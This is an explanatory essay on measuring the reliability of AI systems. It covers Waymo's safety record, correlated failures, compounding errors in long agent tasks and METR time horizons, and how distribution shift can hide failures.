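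- About 32% of human injury crashes never reach the police, by a national estimate, so Waymo raises the human rate to allow for them. Without this correction the 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. There is no such correction for serious injuries.
- Waymo adjusts for where its cars drive, but not for the time of day. Its cities get hardly any snow, and the comparison leaves out motorways.
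- The cars can ask a person at a remote centre for help, so the record belongs to the cars and these people together.

Most of the evidence also comes from Waymo or its partners. In July 2026, when Waymo's record stood at over 220 million miles and a 94% reduction in serious crashes, Quartz reported that critics wanted more independent studies. Outsiders can repeat the calculation, though, because Waymo publishes its data and the crash reports go to the federal regulator. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares driverless cars with human drivers by the share of their crashes that falls into each type, which doesn't require mileage. Its results are in the same direction as Waymo's, but shares can't show how often either kind of driver crashes.

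The evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than average human drivers on these streets is strong. The 82% reduction is large enough that a correction of eight points hardly matters. But Waymo obtained most of this evidence by carrying passengers, after it had decided that the cars were safe enough. The record also pools many versions of the software. If Waymo released a new version, the 271 million miles would be evidence about earlier versions, and under Littlewood's cautious rule the count would restart at zero. Waymo doesn't use the record to approve new versions, which go through a separate safety review.

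### When every copy has the same flaw

A fleet builds up exposure quickly because it has many copies of one system, but the copies share their flaws. Suppose a company runs 10,000 identical robots, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking down on any given day. If the breakdowns are independent, the company will see about one a day and almost never more than five. If a shared flaw makes all the robots break down together, the company will see no breakdowns for 27 years on average, and then 10,000 on the same day. The failure rate per robot is the same in both cases, but a repair team that can handle one breakdown a day could not handle 10,000 at once.

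Shared flaws also make a record without breakdowns much less informative, just as related prompts do for a test without failures. The fleet accumulates 3.65 million robot-days in a year. If those were all independent, a year without a breakdown would put the 95% upper bound on the breakdown rate at about one in 1.2 million per robot per day. If the robots always fail together, the year amounts to only 365 trials, and the bound is 0.8% per day, or about three breakdowns of the whole fleet a year.

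One traditional defence is to have separate teams write different versions of a program and take a majority vote of their outputs. If three versions each fail independently on one input in a million, two or more will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. At one input a second, that is about $10^{-8}$ failures per hour. Butler and Finelli point out that without independence the rate could be anything from zero to about $10^{-2}$ per hour. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of a program each processed a million inputs, and versions failed on the same input far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood explains that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails, the next is more likely to fail too. Copies of a single model provide even less protection because they aren't different versions.

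Testing is unlikely to reveal rare joint failures. In Butler and Finelli's example, each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the versions fail together once in ten million hours. Someone could test them for 100 years, probably see no joint failure, and conclude that the versions fail independently. The system would then appear several hundred times more reliable than it is.

The shared weakness may also lie outside the software. Ladkin describes developers who assured assessors that they had deliberately avoided making their program depend on GPS signals. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly. GPS had been available during all the earlier hours of clean operation, so more hours under the same conditions, on any number of copies, wouldn't have exposed the problem. Waymo's intervals have a similar limit. They assume that crashes are separate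 events, which is reasonable for collisions on different streets on different days, but they don't bound the chance that one fault will affect every car in a city at once.

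## Do small errors compound over long tasks?

The calculations so far were about failures across many separate uses. But an AI agent that repairs a program may take hundreds of steps in a single use, each building on the last. A tiny chance of error at each step could add up to a large chance of failing the whole task.

### The formula and what it assumes

Suppose every step has the same chance of error $e$, errors at different steps are independent, and any error ruins the task. The chance of completing all $n$ steps without an error is then $(1-e)^n$, the same formula as for separate uses.

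With an error rate of 0.1% per step, an agent completes 1,000 steps without an error only 37% of the time. If it catches and fixes nine errors in ten, its rate of uncorrected errors falls to 0.01% per step and it succeeds 90% of the time.

In talks in 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used this formula to argue that language models of the current kind had a basic flaw. These models write one token at a time, and LeCun supposed that each token has some chance $e$ of taking the text outside the set of correct answers. The chance that an answer is correct then shrinks exponentially with the answer's length.

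The result changes a lot if any of the assumptions is wrong. Suppose the average error rate is still 0.1%, but half of all tasks carry no risk of error and the other half have a 0.2% error rate at every step. The agent then completes 57% of the 1,000-step tasks instead of 37%. Or suppose errors come in runs of ten rather than independently. One step in a thousand is still wrong on average, but only about one task in ten contains a run of errors, so about 90% succeed.

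The assumption that every error is fatal matters most. Suppose each step has a 0.1% chance of introducing an error, and while an error is present, each step has a 10% chance of finding and fixing it. The chance that an error is present at the end settles at

$$\frac{0.001}{0.001+0.1} \approx 1\%,$$

and it is about the same after 1,000 steps as after 100,000. Programmers who keep running tests on their code work somewhat like this. But an agent that can rewrite a faulty line of code may be unable to recover a payment or a deleted database. For irreversible mistakes the original formula still applies, with $e$ as the rate of those mistakes alone, however good the agent is at repairing the rest.

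LeCun's version may seem to escape this objection, since text that has left the set of correct answers can't return to it. But a model that writes "that was wrong" and starts again may still end with a correct answer, so it never left the set. Its ability to recover lowers $e$, and $e$ can differ from one token to the next. The general formula is

$$\Pr[\text{success}] = \prod_{t=1}^{n}(1-h_t),$$

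where $h_t$ is the hazard rate, the chance of failing at step $t$ given no failure so far. This is true of any agent. How badly long tasks go depends on how large the hazard rate is and whether it stays constant, falls or rises as the task goes on.

### Copying an expert who never gets lost

Researchers studied compounding errors well before today's language models, in imitation learning, where a model learns to act by copying an expert. Suppose a car learns to steer from recordings of a careful driver. The driver stays in the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain almost no views from the edge of the road. A small steering mistake can take the car to a position the recordings don't cover, where further mistakes are more likely.

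Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed in 2010 that if the learner makes mistakes in a share $e$ of the situations the expert meets, its total cost over $T$ steps can exceed the expert's by an amount of order $T^2e$. If each mistake cost one unit and had no after-effects, the expected cost would be only $Te$. But a learner that gets lost can keep making mistakes for all the remaining steps, on average half the task. With $e$ at 0.1% and 100 steps, the expected cost is 0.1 units without after-effects and about 5 units if the learner never recovers. The error rate on the expert's situations is 0.1% either way, so a test set of the expert's recordings can't distinguish the two cases.

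In 2011 Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The learner drives, the expert labels each situation it reaches with the right action, and the developers add these labels to the training set and retrain. After several rounds the training set includes the situations that the learner's own mistakes lead to. The learner's shortfall relative to the expert then grows roughly in proportion to $T$, provided that a single mistake is easy to recover from. The method needs an expert who is willing to keep labelling and a place where the learner can make mistakes safely.

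Language models have a similar gap between training and use. In early training they predict the next token of text that people wrote, but in use they continue text that they partly wrote themselves. Reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts gives it practice in situations that its own actions lead to, although a reward provides much less information than an expert's correction would.

The $T^2$ bound is a worst case, and later work shows when it is too pessimistic. In 2024 Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra analysed error over whole demonstrations instead of single steps. In the simplest case, the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and the learner has a million candidate policies (rules for choosing actions) and picks one that matches the expert throughout 1,000 demonstrations. A policy that departs from the expert at some point in 2% of runs has about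 a two-in-a-billion chance of matching all 1,000, so the chance that any of the million candidates is that bad and still matches is less than 0.2%. The chosen policy therefore almost certainly copies the expert perfectly in at least 98% of runs, however many steps a run has. The argument assumes that longer tasks don't require a larger set of candidates, which may not hold for tasks that need new skills as they go on.

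It also assumes that the learner can match the expert exactly. A robot arm can't, because its movements vary continuously and it will always be slightly off. Max Simchowitz, Daniel Pfrommer and Ali Jadbabaie proved in 2025 that the error can then grow exponentially with the length of the task, which is worse than $T^2$. This can happen even in systems where small disturbances die out on their own, if the learner's policy is smooth and deterministic. Policies that fix several movements in advance can avoid the problem, and so can demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of situations.

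### Running totals and a model's own mistakes

Akshit Sinha and colleagues tested language models on long but simple tasks in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, a 2025 paper. They started from the simple formula. If a model gets each step right with probability $s$, the number of steps it can complete with probability $p$ is

$$H_p = \frac{\ln p}{\ln s}.$$

At 99% accuracy per step, a model has an even chance of completing 69 steps. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing 693. This improvement of 0.9 points makes the achievable task ten times longer, though on a test of single steps it would look like a final small gain from a method near its limit.

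Sinha and colleagues then checked whether accuracy per step stays constant. They gave models a list of words, each with a number, and at every turn named some words whose numbers the model had to add to a running total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge, so any failures were in carrying out the steps. They judged each update against the model's own previous total, so one wrong total didn't automatically make the later steps wrong.

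Accuracy per step still fell as the task went on, partly because of the models' own mistakes. When the researchers edited the history to contain more wrong totals, models, including larger ones, made more errors on the next steps. As with the car at the edge of the road, earlier mistakes made later ones more likely. A model that has learned to match the text it continues may treat a history full of errors as a pattern to follow.

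Models trained to reason at length before answering didn't show this effect. They could also carry out far more steps in one turn, more than 1,000 in GPT-5's case. So the chance of an error at each step rose in some models but not in all. But addition is an unusually clean task. An agent that misreads a customer's request at the start may reason carefully from the wrong premise for the rest of the job.

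### METR's time horizons

The most widely used evidence on more realistic work comes from METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a task's length by how long a human expert takes to complete it. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time. The horizon doesn't measure how long an agent can work alone, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

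The tasks cover software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt them and averages the times of those who succeed. Each agent then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

$$\Pr[\text{success}] = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}.$$

Here $t$ is the human time for the task, $h$ is the 50% horizon, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. On the same curve, the 80% horizon is $h \times (1/4)^{1/\beta}$.

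METR counts only connected work as a long task. Solving 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems is a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because the problems could go to 1,000 people at once. Debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new fault, can be a long task.

METR publishes 50% and 80% horizons but not 99% ones. A METR researcher estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths. That is also how many tasks an agent would have to pass without a failure to show, by the rule of three, that its failure rate is below 1%. The tasks would have to be almost free of faults as well. If 2% of them were impossible to pass because of mistakes in their instructions or scoring, no agent could score above 98%, and METR would estimate every agent's 99% horizon as zero.

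Long tasks are scarce too. The suite in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) has 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person eight hours or more. METR timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. On 8 May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with these tasks.

The estimates were already uncertain below that level. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR found that leaving out the tasks with public solutions cut this to about 7 hours. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the 50% horizon fell from about 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled. The original failures on these short tasks had flattened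 the fitted curve, so it reached 50% at a longer task length.

METR updated its measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the new suite includes much longer tasks, and that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task that the best models can complete has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The models still did worse than people on work that calls for judgement instead of a checkable answer.

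The growth rate is more certain than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, whereas a consistent error in the human times could make individual horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Horizons also depend on the kind of work. In an earlier comparison by METR, they were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software tasks.

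### From a 50% horizon to a 99% horizon

A user who needs 99% reliability has to extrapolate from the middle of the curve, so its shape matters. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest shape, a constant hazard rate. An agent that hasn't yet failed is equally likely to fail in each minute of the task, measured in the time a human would take. Under this model, an agent's 50% horizon is like a radioactive half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

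This is the formula $(1-e)^n$ again, with minutes in place of steps. It fitted METR's data about as well as the logistic curve did, with one adjustable number instead of two. It predicts that an agent's 80% horizon is 0.32 times its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had measured 15 minutes and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. Ord suggested that long tasks might consist of many subtasks, all of which must succeed, and that agents were bad at recovering from earlier mistakes. He presented this as a starting point and asked for a proper statistical test.

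Gus Hamilton carried one out in January 2026 with a more flexible formula, the Weibull curve:

$$\Pr[\text{success}] = e^{-(t/\lambda)^k}.$$

$\lambda$ sets the scale and $k$ sets the shape. The hazard is constant if $k$ is 1 and falls as the task goes on if $k$ is less than 1. With $k$ at 0.6, the hazard after ten hours is about 40% of the hazard after one hour. The following month, Ord reported in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that Hamilton's estimates of $k$ were below 1 for every model and clustered around 0.6. Ord changed his mind because the difference from 1 was statistically significant for every model. A better fit alone would have proved little, since a curve with an extra adjustable number always fits at least as well.

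A falling hazard sounds like good news, and for very long tasks it is. For short tasks it is bad news, because a curve that passes through the same 50% point must have more of its failures early on. Under the Weibull curve, the horizon for any success rate $p$ is

$$T_p = T_{50}\left(\frac{\ln(1/p)}{\ln 2}\right)^{1/k}.$$

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the longest that METR's earlier tasks could measure reliably. The logistic curve in the table has the same 80% horizon as the Weibull curve, so that the two differ only in shape.

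| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a 160-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 5.2 hours | 14 minutes | 0.1% |
| Weibull, $k = 0.6$ | 2.4 hours | 50 seconds | 6% |
| Logistic | 2.4 hours | 1.8 minutes | 16% |

An agent that succeeds half the time on tasks that take a programmer two days might be 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person less than a minute. If the 50% horizon were a 40-hour week, the 99% horizon would be 35 minutes under constant hazard and about 2 minutes under the Weibull curve. If all horizons doubled every 3.6 months, the 99% horizon would reach any given length about 22 months after the 50% horizon did, assuming constant hazard, or about three years after, assuming the Weibull curve.

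The data don't show which curve is right. METR compared several by leaving out one family of similar tasks at a time and predicting the results on it. A logistic curve with the same steepness for every model did best, while the Weibull curve and most of the other logistic versions did about equally well. All of them pass close to the same points in the middle, where most of the data are, but they separate at the extremes. Ord notes that the Weibull fit gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as the logistic fit, a far wider gap than in the table, where the two curves agree at 80%. He slightly prefers the Weibull curve because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, but he concludes that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain.

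The human results are another reason for caution. Hamilton's estimate of $k$ for the people who attempted METR's tasks was about 0.37. Taken literally, this would mean people with a 50% horizon of 16 hours reach 99% reliability only on tasks that take 0.6 seconds or less. METR says that its human testers often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task, so the low figure may partly reflect the conditions of the test.

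### Why the hazard may only seem to fall

Ord pointed out in 2025 that a mixture of tasks can make the hazard rate fall with task length, even if agents don't become more reliable as they work. Suppose half of all tasks have a high constant hazard and half have a low one. As length increases, the agent soon fails nearly all the high-hazard tasks. The remaining successes come from the low-hazard tasks, so the average hazard falls even though each task's hazard stays the same.

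METR's results suggest that this effect is large. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, which are close to GPT-5's 50% horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. As with GPT-4o on τ-bench, the failures cluster in particular tasks. Whether GPT-5 succeeds therefore depends mostly on which task it gets, and much less on chance errors during the task.

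A more basic problem is that the curves use only how long each task takes a human and whether each attempt succeeded, not when an attempt went wrong. They compare short tasks with long ones, so they can't show directly whether an agent is more or less likely to fail in its tenth hour than in its first.

The time a task takes a human is also an uneven measure of how likely an AI is to fail at it. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems with a model that estimates how hard each task is for AI, instead of assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes but rises steadily on either side. If the risk of failure were constant per minute of human time, an agent with a 50% chance of completing a 30-minute task should complete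 a 2-minute task about 95% of the time. With nearly flat difficulty, the two success rates should be much closer. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curves also predicted results on unseen tasks better than the standard curves did.

### Studies that report a rising hazard

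Two papers from 2026 seem to contradict Hamilton. They report that failures accumulate faster than a constant hazard would predict, but both results depend on how the researchers measured task length and failure.

Khanal and colleagues sorted their tasks into four groups by how long they take a human: up to 5 minutes, 5 to 30 minutes, 30 to 120 minutes, and longer. Qwen3 30B, one of the ten models, passed 75.8% of the short tasks. The researchers treated tasks in the 30-to-120-minute group as four times as long as short ones, so a constant hazard predicted a pass rate of $0.758^4$, or 33%, but the model passed 22%. They call such decay "super-linear" and attribute it to agents that persist in a wrong approach.

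The assumed factor of four doesn't match the human times. A 75-minute task is 15 times as long as a 5-minute one, so a constant hazard per human minute would imply a success rate of under 2%. The actual rate of 22% is far higher, so the hazard per human minute falls steeply. Averaged over all ten models, success even rose slightly from the third group to the longest, from 50.5% to 52.1%.

A factor of four could still be reasonable if it described the number of steps an agent takes, but that number varies with the kind of work. Document tasks that take people 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, whereas software tasks that take people equally long need 15 to 25. The hazard rises or falls depending on whether one counts minutes or steps, and a single factor for all kinds of work fits neither measure well.

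Khanal and colleagues also report that GLM-4.5 Air ended 1% of short tasks, but 25% of the longest ones, without completing even the first subtask. They take this as a sign that errors lead to more errors. It could equally mean that long tasks are harder from the start, since an agent that fails at the first subtask has had little time to accumulate mistakes.

The researchers looked inside runs for what they call meltdowns, in which an agent stops making coherent progress. Their detector flags a run when the mix of tools in the last five calls suddenly becomes much more varied. It flagged up to 19% of runs for the strongest models, which the researchers attribute to those models' more ambitious strategies. The detector could miss an agent that keeps repeating one tool call, because repetition makes the mix less varied. Giving agents a notepad for recording what they had learned didn't help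 on long tasks, and for most models it made the results worse.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) followed nine models step by step through artificial tasks, such as updating several account balances over a series of transactions. In long runs, average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last third. Mittal describes this as a rising hazard, but a hazard rate counts only runs that haven't yet failed, and these averages include steps taken after a run's first mistake.

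The difference is large enough to produce the whole effect. Suppose an agent has a constant 5% chance of going wrong at each step and never recovers. Across many 30-step runs, an average of 76% of the first ten steps will be correct but only 27% of the last ten, because more runs will already have gone wrong. A fall from 58% to 44% could therefore occur whether the chance of going wrong at each step rises, stays constant or falls.

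Mittal's projections for longer tasks also don't match the formula used to explain them. The paper gives an average reliability of 0.61 per step and projects success rates of 42% on 8-step tasks and 24% on 100-step tasks, supposedly by the geometric formula. But $0.61^8$ is about 2%, and $0.61^{100}$ is practically zero. No single per-step reliability fits both projections, since 42% over 8 steps requires 0.90 and 24% over 100 steps requires 0.986. Averaging the separate curves of strong and weak models could produce such a slow decline, but according to the paper, the projections use the average reliability. These inconsistencies make the projections unsuitable for planning.

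Mittal's experiment on what causes the decline is more informative. Mittal gave models the same operations in three ways: one at a time with the full history, one at a time with a shortened history, and all at once. Success fell more steeply with the number of steps when the history was shortened, which suggests that long histories were not the main problem. Sinha and colleagues had found that a history containing mistakes harms performance. The two results are compatible because a history contains both an agent's errors and the record it needs to continue.

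The best evidence for a rising hazard in Mittal's paper comes from a different task, in which an agent has to follow a hidden chain by looking up each link to find the next. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded every time on chains of two and four links, 87% of the time on eight and 13% on sixteen. A constant hazard would have given about $0.87^2$, or 76%, on sixteen. The scores are all multiples of one fifteenth, so each probably comes from only 15 attempts, but the gap is much too large to be luck. However, the smaller Qwen2.5-7B did better on sixteen links than on four, which a steadily rising hazard can't explain. The nine models tested are also well behind current ones, so the length at which they began to fail badly is out of date. Even so, a developer who tested Qwen2.5-72B only on chains of up to four links would have missed its failures on longer ones.

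## What happens when inputs in use differ from the test set?

A distribution shift is a difference between the inputs in the test and those in use. A developer creates one by testing a model on short tasks and then giving it long ones. A change in task length is easy to notice, but other differences can go unnoticed for months, and even a small one can multiply a low error rate.

### New inputs and new answers

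The probability of meeting an input $x$ whose right answer is $y$ has two factors:

$$P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x).$$

A model's error rate depends on how common each input is and how likely the model's answer is to be right for that input. Either can differ between the test set and use.

In covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer to each input stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. The spam filter could face the same problem when a new customer gets most of their mail in Portuguese.

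In concept shift, the relation between inputs and correct answers changes. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) mentions revised treatment protocols, after which patients may have different outcomes from earlier patients with the same recorded details. Similarly, a shop's newsletter that was once welcome may become spam after the user unsubscribes. An engineer can often detect covariate shift by comparing old and new emails, but would need new labels to detect this change because the newsletter itself is the same.

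Which kind is more common depends on the data. According to *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), changed inputs dominate in computer vision, because people label images consistently. In tables of records, the relation between inputs and labels often changes because the table leaves out something important. Two hospitals might record the same facts about their patients but treat them with different drugs.

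Label shift, a change in how common each correct answer is, can also change the error rate. Suppose the filter wrongly hides 1% of legitimate mail and lets through 5% of spam. If half of all mail is spam, its error rate is 3%. If spam rises to 90% of mail, the error rate becomes 4.6%, although the filter handles each kind of email as well as before. In practice, several kinds of shift usually happen together, and *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* warns that a remedy for one kind may not work on a mixture.

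### A guarantee that is weakest for rare failures

There is a general limit on how much harm a shift can do to the error rate. The total variation distance between two distributions $P$ and $Q$ is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one set of cases:

$$\text{TV}(P,Q) = \sup_A |P(A) - Q(A)|.$$

Let $P$ describe the test and $Q$ describe real use, and let $A$ be the set of all cases that the model gets wrong. Its error rate is $P(A)$ in the test and $Q(A)$ in use, so the two can't differ by more than the distance:

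$$R_Q(f) \leq R_P(f) + \text{TV}(P,Q).$$

Suppose a model has a test error of 0.1%. In use, 99% of inputs come from the same source as the test, but 1% are of a new kind that the model gets wrong half the time. The overall error rate is then

$$0.99 \times 0.1\% + 0.01 \times 50\% \approx 0.6\%,$$

six times the test error. The total variation distance here is 1%, so the bound allows an error rate of up to 1.1%, eleven times the test error. The model would come close to that if it got all the new inputs wrong.

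The bound adds the same amount to the test error however low that error is, so it is least informative about the rarest failures. If a serious failure happens once in a million test inputs, a change in one input in 10,000 could make it about a hundred times as common.

The distance is also hard to measure. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (*A theory of learning from different domains*, 2009) proved a version of the bound with separate terms for changed inputs and changed answers. They point out that nobody can estimate the distance accurately from finite samples without assumptions about the distributions. For example, almost every email is unique, so two samples from the same inbox would share almost no emails and could look completely different.

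Their solution was to count only the differences that matter to a limited class of rules. An engineer trains a classifier to tell old emails from new ones, and the better it does, the further apart the two sources are. This needs no labels of spam or not spam. But the resulting bound includes the combined error on both sources of the best single rule, which the engineer can't measure without labels from the new source. It also includes an allowance for sampling error:

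$$4\sqrt{\frac{2d\ln(2m)+\ln(2/\delta)}{m}},$$

where $m$ is the number of emails from each source, $1-\delta$ is the confidence level and $d$ measures how flexible the rules are. For a simple linear rule that uses nine features of an email, $d$ is 10. With a million emails from each source and 95% confidence, the allowance is about 7 percentage points, or 70 times a test error of 0.1%. The theory explains what error under shift depends on, but it can't certify a low failure rate.

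### Fifty networks with the same test score

The bound applies to any model, so it gives no reason to prefer one of two models with the same test error, even though their errors under shift can be very different. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different models that do about equally well on held-out data.

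They illustrate this with a standard model of epidemics. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at a rate of about $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is how fast the disease spreads and $D$ is how many days a person stays infectious. Early data determine only this difference. A growth rate of 0.2 per day fits both $\beta = 0.3$ with $D = 10$ and $\beta = 0.45$ with $D = 4$. Yet about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case, and about 12% in the second. More data from the same early weeks would hardly help distinguish the two cases.

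D'Amour and colleagues trained the same image classifier on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed, which sets the network's starting parameters and the order of the training images. They then tested all 50 networks on ordinary ImageNet pictures and on distorted copies.

| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across the 50 networks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
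| Brightened | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Low contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

The networks' scores varied more than twenty times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst of the 50 networks would be about 11 points apart on pixelated images and half a point apart on ordinary ones. The small differences on ordinary images didn't reliably predict which networks would do well on distorted ones. Scores on one type of distortion were also poor predictors of scores on another, so a developer who picked the best network for pixelated images might not get one that does well on low-contrast images.

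These networks are old, but a much larger network in the same study, first trained on a far bigger collection of images, was only partly better. Its accuracy on pixelated images averaged 55.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. On low-contrast images the standard deviation was 1.9 points, compared with 0.1 on ordinary images.

The researchers found the same pattern in a system that screens photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. They trained ten versions that differed only in their random starting point for the last stage of training. Their performance varied more on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test. Two versions had nearly identical calibration on the four familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the new one. A clinic with the new camera could therefore get a better or worse system by luck, and the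 developer's ordinary test wouldn't show which.

A test set can favour the wrong model, which is a different problem from underspecification. D'Amour and colleagues describe a skin-cancer classifier that relied on ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious spots. The test images had these marks too, so using them raised the classifier's score. A model that ignored the marks might do better on unmarked skin but would score lower on the test.

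### When better test scores go with better results elsewhere

Models that do better on a test usually do better on new data too, which we might not expect if they often learned such shortcuts. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and compared their accuracy on data from the training source with their accuracy on data from elsewhere. When each model was plotted by its two accuracies on rescaled axes, the points lay almost exactly on a line for many shifts. On the rebuilt ImageNet test, the line accounted for 99.6% of the variation in accuracy among 219 models. On satellite images from later years, with accuracy measured in the region of the world where each model did worst, it accounted for 98.4%.

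The pattern held for old and new kinds of model, for different amounts of training data and at different points during training. Accuracy was usually lower on the new data, but by a predictable amount. This is good evidence that efforts to raise ordinary test scores also improve performance under many moderate shifts in the inputs.

The finding by Miller and colleagues doesn't contradict the experiment with 50 networks. They compared models with widely varying test accuracy, whereas D'Amour and colleagues kept test accuracy almost constant and examined the remaining differences. The kind of shift also matters. The differences D'Amour and colleagues found were small for brightened images and large for pixelated ones. Miller and colleagues found some distortions for which the line fitted badly, including one type of random noise that brought the figure down to 44%.

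The clearest failure was in detecting tumours in tissue images from a hospital that had contributed no training data, where staff stained and scanned the tissue differently. Models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on the new one. Averaging ten training runs of each model didn't remove the variation, but artificially varying the training images reduced it considerably.

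The line can even slope downwards, so that models with higher accuracy on the original source have lower accuracy on the new data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) reproduced this with handwritten digits whose colour usually matched their label, though less often in the new data. The slope was downward when some training labels were wrong and the models fitted every one of them. Removing the wrong labels, or stopping training before the models had fitted them, restored the usual upward slope.

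Even a precise line is of limited use for a safety decision, because drawing it requires testing several models on labelled data from the new source. Anyone with that data could directly test the model they plan to use.

### What "the worst model for 6-75 percent" means

*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) study of failures hidden inside the upward-sloping lines. Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, says in MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* that the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data", but the paper supports a weaker statement.

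For each dataset, the researchers trained between 710 and 4,200 models on data from one setting and recorded which examples from a new setting each model got right. A search program then looked for a subset of the new examples on which models with higher accuracy in the first setting did worse. The researchers checked each subset on models that they had kept out of the search. The range comes from the largest subset in each dataset for which the correlation was −0.3 or lower:

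| New data | Examples | Largest such subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches of objects | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |
| Wildlife at a new camera site | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Tissue from one new hospital | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Photographs from another collection | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Tissue from a second new hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Online comments on other groups | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
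| Chest X-rays from another hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |

(The shares here come from dividing the counts. The paper gives the last one as 75% in one place and 77% in another.)

A correlation of −0.3 across hundreds or thousands of models is a tendency, so the top model in the first setting could still finish in the middle on the subset, or even near the top. The range doesn't mean that the best model misdiagnosed up to 75% of patients, or that it came last on their X-rays. The negative correlation was stronger for the 55,000 X-rays, at −0.60.

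Better models could do worse on 77% of the X-rays, even though the correlation over all of them was +0.86, because a large gain on a few patients can outweigh small losses on many. Suppose model A beats model B at the first hospital, and both then read 100 X-rays at the second. On 77 of them, A gets 60 right and B gets 63. On the other 23, A gets 22 right and B gets 10. A gets more right overall, 82 to 73, although B is more accurate on the larger group.

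The search was designed to find the least favourable subset, so selection explains some of the effect. Several checks suggest that it doesn't explain all of it. The effect held for models that weren't used in the search, though more weakly when their designs differed from those that were. Random subsets kept the usual positive correlation. Subsets of the most frequently misclassified examples had a correlation near zero, so the search hadn't just collected hard images.

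It is less clear who is in the subsets. Salaudeen and colleagues report that X-ray models with better overall results did worse on patients with certain lung-lining conditions. But 68% of X-rays in the subset had this label, compared with 61% in the full set, so the condition explains only part of how the subset differs. The effect didn't appear in models trained on general collections of images and text without extra training on these tasks. Those models may already have been trained on the public datasets, so this isn't strong evidence that they are safer. The study does show that a hospital can't assume the model with the best average is best for most of its patients.

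### When the model changes its own inputs

A hospital could collect new X-rays and test the model again. That is harder when using the model causes the shift. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges higher interest to borrowers who seem likely to default. The higher payments make default more likely, so the prediction is partly self-fulfilling.

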